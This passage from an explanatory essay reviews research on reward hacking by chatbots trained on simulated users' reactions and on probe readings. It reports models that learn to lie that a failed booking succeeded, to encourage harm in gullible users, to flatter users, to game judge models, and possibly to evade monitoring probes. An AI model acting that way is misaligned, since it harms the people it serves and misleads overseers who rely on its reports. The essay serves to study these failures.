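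These precautions rule out some shortcuts. For instance, sympathy may not satisfy a character who wants advice. But one language model plays all the characters, so a weakness in how it judges replies could affect all of them. The researchers also note that praise and deep empathy lowered the emotion score early in training and raised it later. They take this as a sign of real empathy, but their argument uses the score as evidence that the score itself is reliable.

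Versions trained without private notes tended to drift towards stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". One of them still scored 61.7 on the benchmark, so replies could evidently earn a good deal of reward without fitting the situation well.

The researchers then tried a stricter simulator, whose characters revealed less about their feelings and rewarded only replies that met their hidden aims. It responded favourably to 33% of a set of sample replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulator. The chatbot trained on the stricter characters scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the one trained on ordinary characters. It did worse even on a benchmark made up of strict characters, scoring 44.7 against 59.6. Without private notes, it scored only 19.8 on the ordinary benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved characters give a weak model too little feedback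 to learn from. If so, designers who choose whichever simulator trains best will tend to choose one whose characters show their feelings openly and accept general encouragement, which prepares a chatbot poorly for stoic patients.

Other researchers have found chatbots exploiting this kind of judge. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI companion partly on a reward for sounding human. When leading language models were the judges, the companion earned rising rewards by writing strange messages that fooled them. The team replaced these models with its own judge, and criticised the Tencent simulator for using one model both to play the user and to score the conversation.

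*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes similar trouble with a small judge model. Tricks that earned points included very long replies, needless reaffirmation and word-for-word repetition of earlier messages. Adding a reward based on length led to new tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, so a better estimator helps.

The Echo-N1 team's second reward, for empathy, depended on what the user seemed to need. The team inferred this from the recent conversation because it considers people's own accounts of their needs unreliable. For example, someone may say that they like enthusiastic replies but want calm, practical help when under stress. That is plausible, but a designer who distrusts what people say about their needs loses one of the few ways to find out that the inference is wrong. As a partial check, the person who had originally annotated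 each conversation reviewed the inferred needs while the team was preparing the training data.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

A simulator might estimate feelings better if it learned from real users instead of playing invented characters. In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology published simulators of this kind in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They start from the observation that users often don't say what they think of an answer. Someone who gets a poor answer may just rephrase the question.

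Their simulator therefore writes a "latent evaluation state" before each message. It has five parts:

- a thought about the assistant's last answer, in the first person;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- whether the assistant followed the user's instructions fully, partly or not at all;
- a reaction, which is criticism, praise or neither;
- a summary of any criticism or praise, in two to five words.

The training data came from real conversations with ChatGPT. These contain only what users typed, so another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed what the users had been thinking, and the simulator learned from those guesses. Gemini read each conversation up to and including the user's next message and wrote the 238,636 evaluation states. It marked about 14% of them as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral.

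Naous and colleagues also compared the estimates with ratings from the users themselves, which the Tencent researchers had not done. The users had rated their assistant in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. The three trained simulators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that had only been told to act as users. The advantage was clearest for the smaller simulators, and for the largest it could have been due to chance.

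A correlation of 0.4 is modest. The simulator's ranking of the conversations accounts for about 16% of the variation in the users' ranking. Training can still benefit from such a signal if its errors are random, but the assistant can learn to exploit predictable errors, as with the nurses' labels.

The researchers used the simulator's ratings to train a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On a separate set of tasks with detailed checklists, the share of requirements it met rose from 28.78% to 41.44%. When a separate judge model supplied the reward instead, the share was 41.08%, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. The main advantage of training without the separate judge was that it took less than half as much computation.

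This test is more convincing than RLVER's because the checklists were not part of the reward. However, they measured how well the assistant did its tasks, not anyone's feelings. The evaluation states deliberately leave out anything a user could not notice or lacks the knowledge to judge. That makes the simulator more realistic, since real users can't penalise mistakes they don't see. But an assistant trained on the simulator's ratings has no reason to avoid those mistakes, and may even gain by hiding mistakes that users would otherwise have seen.

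### Users who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval or disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

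In a setting modelled on therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. The original model had been safety-trained and almost always responded appropriately, but within a few rounds of training on user feedback, it learned to give that encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved well with everyone else. A robot that did this in a care home with 100 residents would look after 98 properly, and a random check of ten residents would miss both of the others about 81% of the time.

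Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, improved the model's results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The second was to have another language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

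All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that some of their reactions were unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because their result requires only that a small minority react as they assumed.

### One standard for everyone

The model in that experiment could treat people differently because their traits were visible, but RLVER's characters hide their aims. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a chatbot learns when some users secretly want validation and it can't distinguish them from the others.

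Some invented numbers show what one might expect. Suppose that a character who wants validation gives a reward of 0.9 if the chatbot takes their side and 0.3 if it is candid, while everyone else gives 0.5 and 0.6. If nobody wants validation, candour earns more. Now let 24.6% of characters want it. Taking everyone's side earns an average of

0.246 × 0.9 + 0.754 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60,

and being candid with everyone earns

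0.246 × 0.3 + 0.754 × 0.6 ≈ 0.53.

The chatbot does better by siding with everyone, although three quarters of the characters would rather it didn't.

Validation-seekers make up 24.6% of RLVER's actual training set. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of the training set-up the same. They tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The original model told 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed that they were not at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate, but every ten percentage points added to their share raised it by three to four points.

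In the six training runs where validation-seekers made up 24.6% or 50% of the characters, the rate rose by about 13 points on average. It rose by 11 points even when the poster had asked the chatbot to be honest and say if they were wrong. The chatbots distinguished blamed from blameless posters as well as before, but sided with both groups more often.

When the researchers stated the characters' aims during training, the chatbot behaved as Williams and colleagues had observed. It sided with at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

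The effect also persisted when another model's general rating of the conversation, which did not mention agreement or the character's aims, replaced the emotion score. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% still raised the rate by 13 points for blamed posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The second model could read the characters' pleased reactions, so their hidden preference probably still affected its ratings.

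Common tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Five of the six published empathy-trained chatbots that the researchers could assess sided more with blamed posters who asked for honesty than the models they were built on did. For one RLVER model, the difference was three to six points. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the published models differ from their originals in several ways, and because the researchers' advance prediction about two of them was correct for only one.

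RLVER's varied characters protect against a trick that works on only one type of user, but some of them reward the chatbot for something that may not help them. This can happen even when the estimator is right about how everyone feels. Someone who is told that a quarrel was not their fault may really feel better, even if an apology would have ended the quarrel.

### How training strengthens a taste for agreement

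Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common practice of training a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.

Training of this kind usually balances reward against staying close to the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*(*y*):

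new probability of *y* ∝ original probability of *y* × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)).

The number *β* measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsement earns 0.5 more than a correction. With *β* = 1, the rate of endorsement becomes

0.3 × e^0.5 / (0.3 × e^0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.41,

and with *β* = 4 it becomes 0.76. The preference for agreement has stayed the same, and only the pressure has increased.

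Shapira and colleagues also show that average rewards can be a misleading guide to whether training will make a behaviour more common. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while 90% of endorsements earn nothing and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 3. Endorsements average only 0.3, so gentle training makes them slightly rarer. But with *β* = 1, the charming ones gain so much weight that the rate of endorsement rises from 30% to about 43%.

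To see how common the problem is, the researchers had several public reward models score answers to many questions that each contained a user's mistake. For each question, 64 answers endorsed the mistake and 64 corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. As a program chose the highest-scoring answer from more candidates, it endorsed the mistake more often on these questions and less often on the rest, where the reward favoured the truth.

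Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare the answers. A rater may prefer a reply that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Because raters may share the mistake, the researchers conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. RLVER is similar, since the character who complains also sets the score.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is exactly 0.5 in the first example. But the penalty requires a detector of endorsement, and they acknowledge that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. For a care robot, the detector would be a second estimator that the robot could fool.

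### Asking again after the consequences

Delaying the rating is another possible remedy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people who rate advice straight away have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth 1 if it has this feature and −1 if it doesn't. If *b* is the shopper's belief that it does, the purchase looks to them as if it is worth

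*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1.

A chatbot that falsely says "yes" might raise *b* to 0.9, and the shopper will rate the conversation as if the purchase were worth 0.8. If the true probability is 0.1, the purchase is worth −0.8. Lying changes the shopper's belief but not the television, so a rating given after the television arrives would not reward the lie.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and may harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. In their main experiments, a language model works out what happens after a simulated shopper chooses, and only then rates the chatbot. The simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but if it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, the chatbot can't distort it to get a better rating.

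They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people in an invented online shop. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. The researchers also scored how well each decision served the participant. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price; buying nothing scored 0; and buying an unsuitable product scored −1.

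| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, participants were about equally pleased with the two chatbots. A designer who collected only immediate ratings would have concluded that the first chatbot was at least as good as the second, even though the first left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

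Delayed ratings would help with some of the care robot's tricks. A patient given a muscle relaxant can describe the pain once the drug wears off, and someone who believed a false reassurance may find out that it was false. But the method works in the shop because the simulator can reveal the facts from a list of product features, and nobody has such a list for pain. If the simulator is built on the false assumption that a drug relieves pain, the simulated patient will wake up grateful, and the robot will learn to give the drug. Liang and colleagues note that complicated, drawn-out situations would need more elaborate simulations.

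### Simulated patients and real ones

In RLVER, the emotion score defines what a character feels, so it can't be wrong about the character. A chatbot trained on that score could therefore never reveal the care robot's basic problem, in which the estimate of suffering falls without any reduction in the suffering itself.

Designers could use simulated patients to expose this problem. Balogh could tell that the carer was hiding harm because his small simulated world kept the harm to thirsty people separate from the reports about it. A simulated patient could have a pain level that neither the robot nor the estimator can see, and rules for how pain affects the patient's face and words. Some patients would be stoics, and some would respond to muting. After training the robot on the estimator, the designers could check whether the hidden pain had gone down.

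If the robot exploited the estimator in a simple simulation, that would be a good reason to keep it away from real patients, since it may well do the same in a hospital. A good result would be less informative, because the simulated stoics would behave as the designers expected stoics to behave, and the drugs would have only the effects the designers had thought of.

Simulations also can't show how common a problem is among real people. Williams and colleagues chose to make 2% of their simulated users susceptible, and the 24.6% share of validation-seekers in RLVER reflects how many scenarios the Tencent researchers wrote on each theme.

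Comparing a simulator with real people, as Naous and colleagues did, can correct some of these assumptions. For suffering, the comparison would usually rely on patients' reports, so it would be least useful for patients who understate their pain and impossible for infants and others who can't report it. A simulator also couldn't learn from chat logs how a paralysed patient responds to treatment, because a patient who can't respond doesn't produce any.

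## Human sympathy and the separation of beliefs from rewards

People can feel terrible about a friend's illness without seeing or hearing the friend. Their distress depends on what they believe about the friend's condition, so sympathy is somewhat like a reward on inferred suffering. Sympathy often leads people to help, which suggests that such a reward can work, at least in human brains. It also fails in ways that care robot designers would want to understand.

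### Distress caused by a belief

In *Social drives 1*, an essay from November 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social feelings, describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards and penalties, such as those for eating when hungry and for pain. One of them, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away.

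Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a brain might work like this. Evolution could build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone has good reason to think is nearby. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own built-in reactions from everything it knows, and that these predictions can trigger the reactions. Closing your eyes would then not help, just as covering the camera did not help the planner.

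Byrnes's earlier essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) suggests a mechanism. Built-in detectors for faces, voices and other human features turn on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person", and a learned predictor extends this signal to people who are absent. While the signal is on, the brain briefly ignores the state of its own body, so it can treat any feeling it represents at that moment as the other person's. Byrnes also suggests that such predictors learn only while attention is on the real thing, so imagination can use them without retraining them.

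This is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes is confident about the built-in detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls his specific circuit for compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the brain the signal for other people would be.

Researchers also disagree about whether sympathy needs a reward of its own. Beren Millidge argues that it arises by default, because a brain represents "I am in pain" and "Ahmed is in pain" in similar ways, and a learned dislike of the first spreads to the second. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that someone who likes tofu might expect to like feta because the two look alike, but one taste would correct the mistake. Similarly, a child would soon learn that someone else's hug doesn't feel like anything, and the child's pleasure at seeing it would fade. If Byrnes is right, designers can't expect a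 robot that avoids damage to itself to care about patients as a side effect, and would have to build in a reward that depends on the patients.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five reasons why someone might feel no sympathy, or less than usual, for a person who is suffering. They may not be thinking about the sufferer at all. They may be thinking about the sufferer but not really seeing a person, for instance because they are looking at a deformity instead of a face. They may see the sufferer as an enemy, whose suffering they welcome, or as someone unimportant. Or they may wrongly think the sufferer is fine.

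A simplified formula shows how these differ:

reward = −*a* × *p* × *f* × *m* × *Ẑ*.

*Ẑ* is the estimate of the other person's suffering, as before. The factor *a* is 1 if the observer is paying attention and 0 if not, and *p* is 1 if the observer sees a person and 0 if not. The factor *f* is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and *m* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how important the other person seems. Suppose someone's suffering is 8 on a scale of 10.

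| Observer's state | Changed term | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to an important friend and sees the suffering | None | −8 |
| Thinks about something else | *a* = 0 | 0 |
| Does not see a person | *p* = 0 | 0 |
| Sees an enemy | *f* = −1 | +8 |
| Sees someone unimportant | *m* = 0.25 | −2 |
| Wrongly thinks the person is fine | *Ẑ* = 1 | −1 |

Help that halves the suffering would raise the reward from −8 to −4. In this example, each of the five failures raises it more than that, and most take less effort than helping. Byrnes therefore expects sympathy to motivate avoidance as well as help. The easiest form of avoidance is to look away and think about something else, but people can also convince themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is really all right.

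Only the last failure is a mistake about how the other person feels. The other four change whether or how the estimate counts, so a more accurate estimator would not prevent them. A robot's designers could prevent them by writing the reward so that it counts every patient on a fixed list, every minute, with the same weight, but they would still have to decide who belongs on the list. Byrnes notes that people also sympathize with things that don't warrant it, such as teddy bears and, in his opinion, LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help.

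Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that other drives keep them from looking away. One is what he calls Approval Reward, the pleasure people take in imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety also draws their attention to the problem whether they like it or not, and love or a wish for company keeps them near the friend. A robot rewarded only for low estimated suffering would have none of these drives.

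Concern for approval also restrains sympathy when the welfare estimate is right. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would give people some motivation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and that concern for what others would think usually stops them. The robot that sedates a patient with a mild headache has sympathy but lacks this concern. People who act distressed can also manipulate sympathetic people, and a patient could get extra attention from a sympathetic robot in the same way.

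### Choosing not to know

Economists have tested whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which one participant chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and the choice also set a stranger's payment. In one version, taking $6 left the stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5. In the other, the stranger's payments were swapped, so taking $6 was best for both.

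Some participants knew they were in the first version, where their interests conflicted with the stranger's. Others did not know which version they were in but could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment and printed the original figures beside their own. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) gives the share of participants in the original experiment who did not click.

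| Result | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Took $5 when they knew of the conflict from the start | 74% | 78% |
| Chose not to find out which version they were in | 44% | 53% |
| Took $5 in the conflict version when they had to ask | 37% | 22% |
| Took $5 in the conflict version after asking | 75% | 40% |
| Took $5 in the conflict version without asking | 0% | 0% |

A short calculation shows why these results are odd. Suppose someone cares only about the two payments, and values a dollar for the stranger at *w* times a dollar for themselves. If they know there is a conflict, taking $5 is worth 5 + 5*w* and taking $6 is worth 6 + *w*, so they take $5 if *w* is above 0.25. If they don't know, looking lets them take $5 in the conflict version and $6 in the other, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Taking $6 without looking is worth 6 + 3*w*. Looking is therefore better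 exactly when *w* is above 0.25, so anyone who would take $5 in a known conflict should also choose to look.

Anyone who would take $5 in a known conflict should therefore look. Since 74% did take $5, at most about 26% had a reason to stay ignorant, yet 44% chose not to look. A planner that cares about the patient's condition loses by covering its own camera, but many of these participants did the equivalent.

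Larson and Capra suspected that the extra click had discouraged people. They replaced the computers with two folders, labelled "reveal" and "do not reveal", which took the same effort to open, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. About half of those who had the choice still chose ignorance. The sample was small, with 54 students, half of whom made no choice and only received money.

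Later studies found the same general result, but its size varied. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. Grossman and Hua looked at 14 of the included studies that had used the original game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, but the share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies.

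Some of this ignorance is probably not deliberate. Grossman and Hua report that in one study the share who remained ignorant dropped sharply when participants saw the stranger's payments unless they chose not to. Inattention may explain a sizeable part of the rest. But inattention alone would not explain why people readily sought information they were not shown by default when ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice.

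These experiments support part of Byrnes's account, since they show people avoiding knowledge that would make them act generously, but they don't show that people are avoiding sympathy. The meta-analysis found evidence that people look for excuses to protect their self-image. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible reasons: fear of looking bad to others, a changed sense of what is appropriate, and anticipated guilt. In the studies Grossman and Hua cite, cues meant to arouse empathy had no effect on ignorance. A stranger who gets $1 instead of $5 is disappointed at worst, so there may have been little suffering to sympathise with.

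### Choosing not to empathise

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, tested avoidance more directly. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards and saw a photograph of a person after each choice, which in the first studies was a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they were told to share the child's feelings and write a sentence about those feelings, while for the other they wrote a sentence about the child's age and gender. Neither choice required them to help or give money.

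Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In one study, both decks asked participants for three words about the person's emotion, and only the empathy deck also asked them to share that emotion. Participants still chose the empathy deck only 41% of the time.

In three studies, Cameron and colleagues compared happy faces with angry or sad ones, and participants avoided empathy about equally for both. If people avoid empathy because others' pain is unpleasant, they should have been more willing to empathise with the happy faces. In another study, participants chose whether to empathise with a refugee for three seconds or ten. They picked the longer option 38% of the time, and those who felt more upset by the pictures did not pick it any less often than the others.

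How hard the task felt mattered more. Cameron and colleagues told some participants, regardless of their actual performance, that they were better at empathy than 95% of people. This group chose the empathy deck 48% of the time in one study and 51% in another, so the avoidance disappeared. Participants told they were only average chose it 22% and 33% of the time. In a supplementary study, people read short descriptions of events instead of looking at bare photographs. They felt more successful at empathising than at staying detached, and chose empathy more than half the time.

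These results count against a simple version of Byrnes's explanation, in which people look away mainly to escape shared distress. But his account mainly concerns friends, and a photograph of a stranger may trigger little sympathy of any kind. In seven further experiments with 1,348 participants, *Motivational effects on empathic choices* (2020) again found that people avoided empathising with strangers. They chose empathy more often when they were paid for it, or when the person was familiar and liked. The effect of familiarity and liking fits the idea that sympathy depends on seeing a friend. Telling participants that empathy reflected on their moral character made no difference, although the researchers thought the message might have been too weak.

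A robot may also learn to estimate suffering carelessly if careful estimates take computing time that it could spend on other rewarded tasks. This could happen even if finding suffering doesn't lower its reward.

### Using a belief without changing it

In most of the failures Byrnes lists, people still know about the suffering. Someone who avoids thinking about a sick friend usually still knows the friend is sick, and will say so if asked. In February 2026, Byrnes argued that this makes human sympathy a useful model for AI.

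Safety researchers generally warn against training a model on readings of its own internal activity. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the score. If the score depends on a reading of the model's beliefs, and training can adjust the part of the network that holds those beliefs, following the gradient may make the reading inaccurate. Byrnes accepts this argument for ordinary language models. But he points out that the brain also computes a reward from its own learned beliefs, and people do not generally lose the ability to tell that their friends are suffering.

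His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Prediction errors update beliefs, while rewards update desires, which he describes as a learned function that scores how good a thought or plan seems. The reward depends on beliefs but does not directly change them, so no gradient directly degrades the reading.

For example, suppose the care robot is 90% sure that a new drug relieves pain, and it scores the plan of giving the drug at 5. It gives the drug and the patient goes on groaning. The robot moves its belief a fifth of the way towards what happened:

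0.9 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.72.

It now believes that the patient is still in pain, so it receives a reward of only 2. The plan's score moves a fifth of the way towards that reward:

5 + 0.2 × (2 − 5) = 4.4.

The first calculation does not include the reward, so the robot does not come to believe that the drug worked just because that belief would bring more reward. Hibbard's agent had the same protection, and Byrnes proposes that brains do something similar while they learn.

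### Plans that avoid the reading

Shortly after publishing the argument, Byrnes corrected it. An AI whose reward falls when a detector finds deception in its beliefs might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Prediction errors don't push it towards the second plan. But if it happens to carry out that plan, it avoids the penalty, and training makes the plan more common.

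Looking away works the same way in people. Suppose that the care robot can stay and help, for a reward of −4, or leave the room and stop thinking about the patient, for a reward of 0. At first it leaves only 1% of the time, by accident. Under the formula that showed how training strengthens a taste for agreement, with *β* = 1, the chance of leaving becomes

0.01 × e⁴ / (0.01 × e⁴ + 0.99) ≈ 0.36.

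The robot's beliefs about the patient are as accurate as before, but it has learned to spend less time where those beliefs would affect its reward, just as a trained policy might learn to knock a camera.

If the robot never left the room, training would have no instance of leaving to reinforce. Byrnes still considers the separated design less obviously doomed than the usual one, because the reward cannot directly create an evasive plan that the AI's model of the world doesn't already contain. He adds that a partly evasive plan may earn some reward, and training could then move step by step towards full evasion. He calls the separated design a research direction that deserves more study and accepts that it may not work.

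A bigger obstacle for current AI is that language models do not store beliefs and desires separately, which Byrnes himself calls a huge difference from brains. The same training signal usually adjusts any part of the network that affects the score. One suggestion is to let rewards based on internal readings change only the parts responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parts, or how to add them without making it less capable.

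Others doubt the comparison with the brain. One critic finds it plausible that the brain rewards itself for simple things it represents internally, such as moving an object from one place to another, but not for anything as complicated as another person's state of mind. Another suggests that people keep reading each other accurately because they need to for many other purposes. Byrnes answers that this would keep the beliefs accurate without keeping them connected to the reward, since someone can understand a friend's pain and feel nothing about it.

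### Training on what a probe reads

Researchers have begun to train language models on probe readings, though for behaviour that is easier to check than suffering. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, tried to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small model from Google.

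The researchers first had the model write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, then checked the claims in these answers. They used the results to train probes to recognise claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the problem. The reward was their readings multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

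The trained model, together with the monitoring system, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Training the model to avoid false claims accounted for 10 percentage points of this, and fixing claims that the probes had flagged accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful afterwards. Without these insertions, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with monitoring and insertions. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

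The reward probes apparently stayed informative. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose the best. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often whether the probes ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. This comparison used a single training run.

This may be partly because, during training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Training could not change the copy, so the reward was separate from the beliefs it was based on, much as Byrnes recommends. The trained model could still affect the probes' readings through what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to fix mistakes was easier in this case than learning to evade the probes, but say this might change with more training.

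The probes were also better at picking out good corrections than the model's own written grades. When the original model wrote 256 versions of each correction, choosing with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. The model's activations evidently contained information that its stated judgements left out, and designers hope the same is true of a robot's beliefs about suffering.

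Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured more directly how training affects a probe. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from the internet. A separate text classifier judged whether the model's replies were toxic.

In their first method, they had the model write five replies to each comment, then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe reading to the one with the highest. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the replies. In the second method, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing high probe readings. After training, they calculated each probe's AUC for telling toxic examples from harmless ones, including the probes used in training, others kept out of it, and new ones trained afterwards.

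| Training method | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, probes kept out | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation with one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
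| Imitation with ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time. Preference training reduced this by over a third, and the probes still worked well afterwards, better than after training on the text classifier's choices. With the penalty, the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes were about as good as those trained after ordinary imitation. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the difference that the probe detects. A simpler possibility is that the probes scored only the original model's replies, before any training, so training could not reward later changes in the readings.

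The evidence is thin because each method had only one training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 test comments. The penalty's apparent benefit amounts to three replies. Other experiments have found that training on internal readings can improve the readings without improving the behaviour.

Wehner and Fritz also could not tell whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic replies. That may be acceptable for toxicity, because the harm comes from the replies and a separate program can count them. Suffering has no comparable independent count against which to check a probe. The probe's AUC after training would measure how well it still agreed with the labels people had assigned, and those labels may be wrong for a stoic or paralysed patient.
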